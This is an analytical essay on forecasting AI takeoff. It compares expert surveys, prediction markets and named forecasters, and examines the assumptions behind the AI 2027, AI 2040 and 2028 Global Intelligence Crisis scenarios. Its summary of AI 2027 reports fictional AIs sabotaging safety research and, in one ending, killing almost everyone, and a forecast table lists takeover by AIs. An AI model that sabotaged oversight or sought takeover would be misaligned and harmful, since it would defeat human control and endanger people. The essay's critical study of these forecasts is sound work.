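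Davidson also uses the recent acceleration to test this, by splitting the loop into links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress has sped up, at least one link must be stronger than people thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also jumped. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should then conclude that ideas were easier to find than expected. Davidson considers this moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, but remains unsure whether one will happen.

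Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and AI can't speed that up much at first. This doesn't limit a software-only explosion, which runs on chips the company already owns, but it matters a lot if r is slightly below 1. In the slowest row of the first table, β is 0.7 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If the company's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes until 2029, the extra chips run more AI researchers and the doublings get shorter, taking a little over two months after three years. If the supply of chips stops growing, the doublings start to get longer again.

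This makes chip supply more important in moderate forecasts than in extreme ones. A forecaster who thinks r is 0.9 expects takeoff to depend on how many factories, turbines and grid connections are ready, while one who thinks r is 3 expects the explosion to be over before the next factory opens.

### Slow spread through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Different things limit the speed of each. Hospitals, courts and banks change slowly, partly for safety and legal reasons, and some knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the methods improve quickly.

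This is persuasive as a forecast about hospitals, but it is less relevant to takeoff, because an AI company doesn't need a hospital's permission to use AI in its own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses a similar complaint from a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see the promised gains. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models lack learning abilities that ordinary jobs require, and calls the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. AI has advanced fastest where results are easy to check, and Patel thinks this has large implications for AI research.

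The two camps agree on more than it first seemed. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether strong AGI is close and how much power it would have in a world that still runs at human speed.

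*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* responds to the general objection that delays would hold back progress by arguing that a fixed lag of a few years between research effort and technological progress would only postpone an acceleration. This reply works if the lag stays the same length, but it is less convincing where each new step needs its own trial, factory or law, because then the delays add up.

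Slow adoption could also weaken the loop by limiting funding. AI companies buy chips with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If businesses take ten years to find profitable uses for AI, the 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power may not last. That would slow takeoff if r is below 1, but if r is well above 1, takeoff may not require more customers than the company already has.

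## Asking experts and forecasters

Models of takeoff depend on inputs that nobody has measured well, so modellers usually estimate them by judgement. A more direct approach is to ask people for the date itself. The five common ways of doing this give people quite different incentives to be accurate.

| Method | Who answers | What accuracy earns | Usual pooling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | Hundreds or thousands of people who publish on AI | Nothing | Average of everyone's probability curves |
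| Standing panel | The same experts, superforecasters and members of the public, repeatedly | A record that others can check | Median |
| Tournament | Anyone who enters | A ranking, sometimes a prize | Median |
| Prediction market | Traders | Money | Market price |
| Public statement | One named person | Reputation, though a bold claim gets attention even if it's wrong | None |

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents means a chance of roughly 30%. The prospect of profit gives traders a good reason to correct prices for events next month, but little reason to correct them for events in 2040. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2040 costs 30 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 40%. The expected gain is a third over 14 years, or about 2% a year, and a savings account might pay more.

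Metaculus awards points instead of money, which avoids that problem but also means forecasters lose no money when they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the central estimates from prediction markets and compute models in the 2030s. Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the definition included robotics.

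### How wording changes the date

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

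The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

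Grace and colleagues also made a subtler change to the question. They asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by particular years. The forecast 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey.

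Answers about takeoff are just as easy to quote selectively. The median respondent gave about even odds that one argument was right: if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was only 10%. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but a writer could cite either one alone as what AI researchers think about an intelligence explosion.

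### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so a change in its answers is less likely to come from a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

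The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century, with a conditional median of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The conditional medians assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

The Forecasting Research Institute once misread one of its own LEAP questions. It first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress, but the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that this scenario had happened. The institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23% despite giving the rapid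 scenario a 0% chance.

### Named forecasters in late 2026

Individuals can predict a date for AGI without defining it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose author, the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without a definition. Benaich grades his own forecasts, and marked two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong, but it is unclear how he could grade this one.

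Two founders of Google DeepMind give more specific forecasts. Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means, roughly, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Hardly any human could do that, so his standard is higher than Legg's, and he can name a later date without being more pessimistic about progress.

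The table compares their views with others from the same weeks. The figures for Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil come from a discussion that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The last row comes from Tadepalli (2026), *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 25 November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
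| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Christiano | November | Takeover by AIs | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
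| Erdil | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Tadepalli | 22 November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 |

Christiano's row is the most surprising, since in 2018 he was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. It is also the hardest to compare with the others, because Mowshowitz's summary of his recent talks reports what he considers possible but gives no probability. Patel calls his threshold superintelligence, but it is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

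The AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance at "under 50%", but his view is closer to theirs than that might suggest. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. But he thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

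Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether the same event will happen by the same deadline, so definitions can't explain the difference. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040. In a year, it will be much clearer which of them was closer.

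Tadepalli doubts a 2027 date for two main reasons. First, METR measured faster AI research at Anthropic, which is weak evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. That step may require data from fields outside AI, which could be slow to collect. Second, extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

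The first argument seems right to me as a point about evidence, but it doesn't show that the step is slow. Someone who already thought that good AI researchers would quickly master other fields can accept this argument and still expect TED-AI in 2027.

### How past forecasts turned out

The AI Digest ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

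| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

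The forecasters predicted slower change than occurred in cybersecurity and revenue, and faster change than occurred in software repair and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many forecasters assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

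People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. Two forecasters can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the following period the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted in spring 2026 that the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be about three and a half hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

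Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A year later, LEAP's experts expected this sooner, giving it a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd. He expected AGI sooner than most, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

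Famous predictions have more often overestimated the speed of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

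Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This is compatible with the Ledger's results, because a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed, but at his company the share had passed 80% by May 2026. A superforecaster who expected progress in mathematics to take ten years longer than it did made a much larger error, but there was no deadline at which to mark that forecast wrong.

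### Who answers, and what they have all read

Two groups given the same definition of HLMI forecast very different dates. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while half of the AI Digest's forecasters expected it by 2030. The surveys were more than a year apart, and opinion was changing quickly, so timing explains some of the gap. But the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and people who follow AI closely enough to subscribe are more likely to expect a lot of progress.

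Selection affects superforecasters too. They earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right, and that habit may make their forecasts worse when a trend is steep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

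Lab leaders have better information than other experts or forecasters because they see unreleased models. But they also raise money from investors who want to hear that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Over the past 18 months, though, adding up to a year to lab leaders' dates would have worked better than ignoring their predictions altogether.

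Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence if they all rely on the same source. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error by about two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only about a quarter, and adding more forecasters hardly helps. Many of the forecasts from November 2026 were made in response to a single METR assessment of one company. If METR overestimated the acceleration, many of those dates are too early for the same reason.

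People who expect AI to develop in the same way can also disagree about the timing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the researchers interviewed described much the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that runs whole research cycles, but they differed widely on when an intelligence explosion would happen and how quickly.

### Pooling a divided group

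Suppose ten forecasters estimate the chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year. Eight think like Felix and say 2%, and two think like Mara and say 90%.

| Pooling method | Group forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6% |
| Mean | 20% |

The median doesn't reflect the minority's view. It would still be 2% if four of the ten agreed with Mara, but would jump to 90% if two more joined them. The mean would rise steadily, from 20% to 37% to 55%. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, falls between the median and the mean here.

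The best way to combine a group's forecasts depends on why its members disagree. If a planner thinks each of ten forecasters is equally likely to be right about takeoff, the mean of their probabilities is the planner's own probability. If two of the ten are outliers who say 90% about everything, the median is safer.

Averaging *durations* hides the minority view again. If the eight expect takeoff to last ten years and the two expect six months, the mean is 8.1 years. Nobody in the group expects that duration, and a reader who sees only the mean would not know that two of them expect a fast takeoff.

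AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then takes the mean of the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 came from this method, so it could reflect a small group who thought HLMI likely by then, rather than thousands of researchers who each gave it a one in ten chance.

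## Justifying a steep timeline in a scenario

A group forecast can spread its probability over decades, but a scenario writer has to pick one path from the distribution, place each event in a particular month, and persuade readers that the path could really happen. The best-known attempt, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), goes from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence in about two and a half years.

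A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. China steals its best model early in 2027. OpenBrain's AIs take over coding in March and improve themselves into superintelligence by December. Company and government officials see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and vote on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and humans stay in charge.

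### How the story got its year

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, which made each period follow from the one before. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. Once they reached one, they scrapped the whole draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people.

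The AI 2027 team chose the year before writing most of the story. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, said in AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that things go at least that fast.

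The mode is a sensible choice for a single date, but choosing the most likely outcome at every point produces an unrealistically calm story. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in the 30 months from July 2025 to December 2027. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such surprises.

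Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. Many of them remembered the year but not the uncertainty. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. But several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the old mode with a new median, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some also mistook results calculated with Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. The team had stated its uncertainty in the original scenario, but Lifland accepts that putting a year in the title contributed to the confusion.

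### Extending the time horizon

The scenario came with numerical supplements on chips, timelines, takeoff, security and the AIs' goals. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Lifland told AXRP that the chip forecast was used directly in the story and that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. The timelines forecast, however, came later and mainly explained what the team already thought. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The timelines supplement is therefore better evidence that 2027 was a plausible date than that the team arrived at it by calculation.

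*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to afford to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer. This threshold is much higher than the Automated Coder.

Their simpler method starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work. Lifland said ten years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. Each gave 45–50% to steady exponential growth and 40–45% to an accelerating curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Here is what the two curves imply before any other adjustment:

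| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | December 2028 |

Disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires moves the forecast date by 28 months on the steady curve but by only eight on the accelerating curve, so a forecaster who trusts the accelerating curve has little need to resolve it.

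The full method adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's simulations gave a median of August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. That median is earlier than both dates in his row of the table, so much of the speed must come from AI's help with its own development.

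### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people have worked for up to eight hours, and predicts when AI will score as well as the best humans. The forecaster then lists everything that still separates such an AI from a superhuman coder and estimates how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. These are the medians, in months:

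| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
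| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Medians don't add up exactly, so the sums are only a rough comparison. FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long projects sooner than the other two did. Its total is still 32 months longer than Lifland's, mainly because it allowed more time for work without clear feedback, where an AI would have to deal with the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people. FutureSearch also allowed far more time for problems that nobody had listed.

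After adjusting for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Even FutureSearch, the most cautious of the three, had an 80% range that began in 2027, which implies roughly a one in ten chance of a superhuman coder by the scenario's date.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. For each later step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips, then divides that time by a *progress multiplier*, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress.

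Take the step from the superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which in this supplement must also be 30 times as fast and as numerous as the human staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland think humans alone would need four years. The multiplier is 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end. At a constant 5, four years of progress would take 9.6 months, and at a constant 25 it would take just under two. If the multiplier grows exponentially as the work proceeds, the answer is in between:

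time = 4 / ln(25/5) × (1/5 − 1/25) ≈ 0.4 years

That is nearly five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a SAR, which brings the median down to 0.3 years, or about four months. The same arithmetic reproduces their other two steps. (A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else.)

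| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Multiplier | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

On these figures, about 118 years of human research fit into roughly one year.

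The steep timeline comes mostly from the multipliers, and the evidence for them is thin. To get the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which fast coding would help, such as putting all the chips on one project at a time (1.5 to 3 times as fast) and wasting fewer of them (1.2 to 2 times). Multiplying these speedups together gave 5.8. The same method gave 417 for the SAR, which they thought was too high, so they used 25, based on two calculations from surveys. One survey had five respondents from AI companies. Another asked eight of the team's friends how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. The implausible 417 is also a reason to doubt the 5, since both came from the same method.

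The human-only times are just as sensitive. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years of research produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more produce a SAR. Those five years multiply the total research done by 1.5. By definition the next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to nearly 34, which takes about 19 more years. If getting from the first AI to a SAR took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the step would take 11 months instead of four.

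FutureSearch thought this step would take humans only 11.5 years but expected it to take a full year with AI. That implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 60 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures. The two groups disagree about how much AI helps rather than how hard the research is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers also imply returns to research, r, of about 4. Davidson and Houlden's range, published around the same time, ran from 0.4 to 3.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher figure by arguing that efficiency measures leave out the value of new abilities. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess program. If old algorithms can't reach some abilities however much compute they use, the new algorithms that do are worth more than an efficiency measure shows. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish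 whether r should be 2 or 4.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism of the timelines supplement came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and who mainly objected to the accelerating curve. All the doublings on that curve together take ten times as long as the first, or 45 months here, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 regardless of its starting length. An AI limited to tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds in March 2025 would reach a ten-year horizon only eight months later than one that started at 15 minutes.

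Lifland answers in an appendix to the supplement that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give the accelerating curve a lower probability. This answers the objection about nanosecond horizons, since nobody would expect such a weak AI to be close to explosive progress. But the date still depends mostly on the 10% figure and the first doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the 10% as certain, and Lifland told AXRP that they chose it because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

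The scenario's case for an accelerating time-horizon trend rested on three arguments. METR's recent doubling times were shorter than its older ones, although few data points showed this. An AI that can handle a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one. And an AI that beats humans at everything shouldn't fail at any task length, so its horizon must eventually be infinite. Titotal objected that the recent speed-up could be a one-off, and fitted another accelerating curve to the same data about equally well. On that curve, the horizon in 2030 is a few months. The infinite-horizon argument also leaves the timing open, since "eventually" could mean 2045. Lifland doesn't really dispute this. He thinks timelines will depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean.

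Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI's help had made progress in early 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's estimate of that help was 3–30%. For the RE-Bench method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to the scores, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The curve also assumed that AI scores would level off well above the best human's. If they levelled off below the best human's score, the method would never predict a superhuman coder.

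Lifland accepted some of the criticisms. He had already revised the model in May 2025 after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic give the results:

| Lifland's median for the superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

The largest correction accounted for ideas getting harder to find and shifted the time-horizon method's forecast by 13 months. The original model assumed that an AI that doubles researchers' speed also doubles the pace of progress from then on, even after the easy discoveries have been made. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug in the original code that had overstated AI's help halfway through the process and made the median forecast about nine months too early. By then the AI Futures Model had replaced both supplements.

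After the May corrections, 2027 was still the most likely year on the time-horizon method and roughly tied with 2028 on the other method. The claim that a superhuman coder might arrive in 2027 therefore survived, but the errors showed that it rested much more on the forecasters' judgement than the original graphs suggested, and that those graphs could add little to that judgement. Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model like this. Lifland agreed with some of the technical points but still thought the exercise worth doing. Lifland's position is stronger, because people with decisions to make will use some estimate anyway, and critics can only find the errors in an estimate if somebody has written it down.

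### Many plausible steps

The general objection to scenarios, that many plausible steps make an unlikely whole, is true of *AI 2027* as a complete story. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals its AIs end up with, and that is one detail among hundreds. But most of the details don't affect how fast AI progresses. For example, superintelligence can still arrive in December 2027 if China never steals the model.

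The steps that do affect the speed are correlated. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI takes over coding by early 2027, and a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. But Lifland argues that an early superhuman coder would be a sign that advances take less computing power and fewer new ideas than people thought, so the next ones would be easier too. If an early superhuman coder raised the chance of a takeoff that fast to 60%, the chance of both would be 15%.

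The objection has more force against the dates. Adding the three medians in the takeoff table gives about nine months, which leads from March 2027 to December 2027, the month when superintelligence arrives in the story. Yet the median from the full simulation is April 2028, because every step has some chance of a long delay. A story in which each step takes its median time is therefore faster than the median story. (Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the difference by saying that they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates.)

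Defenders reply that a concrete path makes critics say which step they reject, and to a fair extent that happened here. Titotal rejected the shape of a curve. FutureSearch rejected the multipliers and the short allowance for work without feedback. Each of these disagreements is about something people could measure, unlike most arguments about whether AGI is "close". Writing a whole alternative scenario is harder than rejecting a step, and although the team offered prizes for rival scenarios, Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

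### When policy sets the date

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a much later date for superintelligence. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although the team does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted its plan, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They move nearly all the world's AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and let AI improve under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and use those AIs to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

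The ten-year difference comes from policy. Reading "2040" as a sign that the team now expects slower technical progress is the same kind of mistake as reading "2027" as its median. Even 2040 is partly a storytelling choice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the explosion follows soon after the AIs become trustworthy "just for narrative flow", and that he would give them until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

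The team wrote the plan as a story to expose its weak points, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". One is the chips that inspectors don't find, which the team estimates at 1.5% of the total. The pause can't last forever because a country could secretly use these chips to build a dangerous AI, which the team calculates would take more than a decade. Other weak points remain hidden because the writers decide how people behave. Alexander says that America is wise in this story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to act believably. One reader of the announcement objected that the story leaves out the possibility that the US government simply takes over the AI companies.

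### When the economy sets the pace

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published in February 2026, attributes the speed of its scenario to the economy. It is written as a memo from June 2028. AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers, who have stopped spending, and loans to companies are going bad. Unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%.

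The scenario's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors sold anyway, and IBM's shares fell by nearly 13%, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI sell-off partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the sell-off to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

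Some selling can be rational even if nobody believes the story. An investor who raises their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from 1% to 4% should value the index about 1% lower. That change can't explain a 13% fall in one company's shares unless the investor thinks that company is especially exposed.

Fortune (2026) reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities answered the memo with current economic data. Data from February 2026 could show that the spiral hadn't started, but not that it couldn't start by 2028. Linas's more damaging criticism is that the story needs the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has, while every force that would normally counteract the change fails at once. This objection concerns how fast companies and governments react, so it barely applies to *AI 2027*, where the early acceleration happens inside one company. A reader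 can believe either story and reject the other without contradiction.

### Questions to ask of any steep scenario

Readers can test scenarios like these by asking which assumption the fast timeline depends on most, how the scenario would change if that assumption were only half as strong, and what people would see first if it were right.

| Scenario | What carries the speed | If it is half as strong | What people would see first |
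|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the superhuman coder | Each doubling takes 10% less time | At 5%, Lifland's ten-year horizon moves from April 2028 to June 2029 | Doubling times that keep shrinking on the same set of tasks |
| *AI 2027*, takeoff | The progress multipliers | The median for superintelligence moves from April 2028 to May 2029 | AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 |
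| *AI 2040* | Inspection technology that is ready in one to two years | It takes two to four years, perhaps too long for a deal made in 2029 to stop superintelligence in 2030 | Working prototypes before the deal |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Economic change at 10 to 12 times the fastest known pace | It is still 5 to 6 times the fastest known pace, but governments have twice as long to respond | White-collar unemployment rising while output grows |

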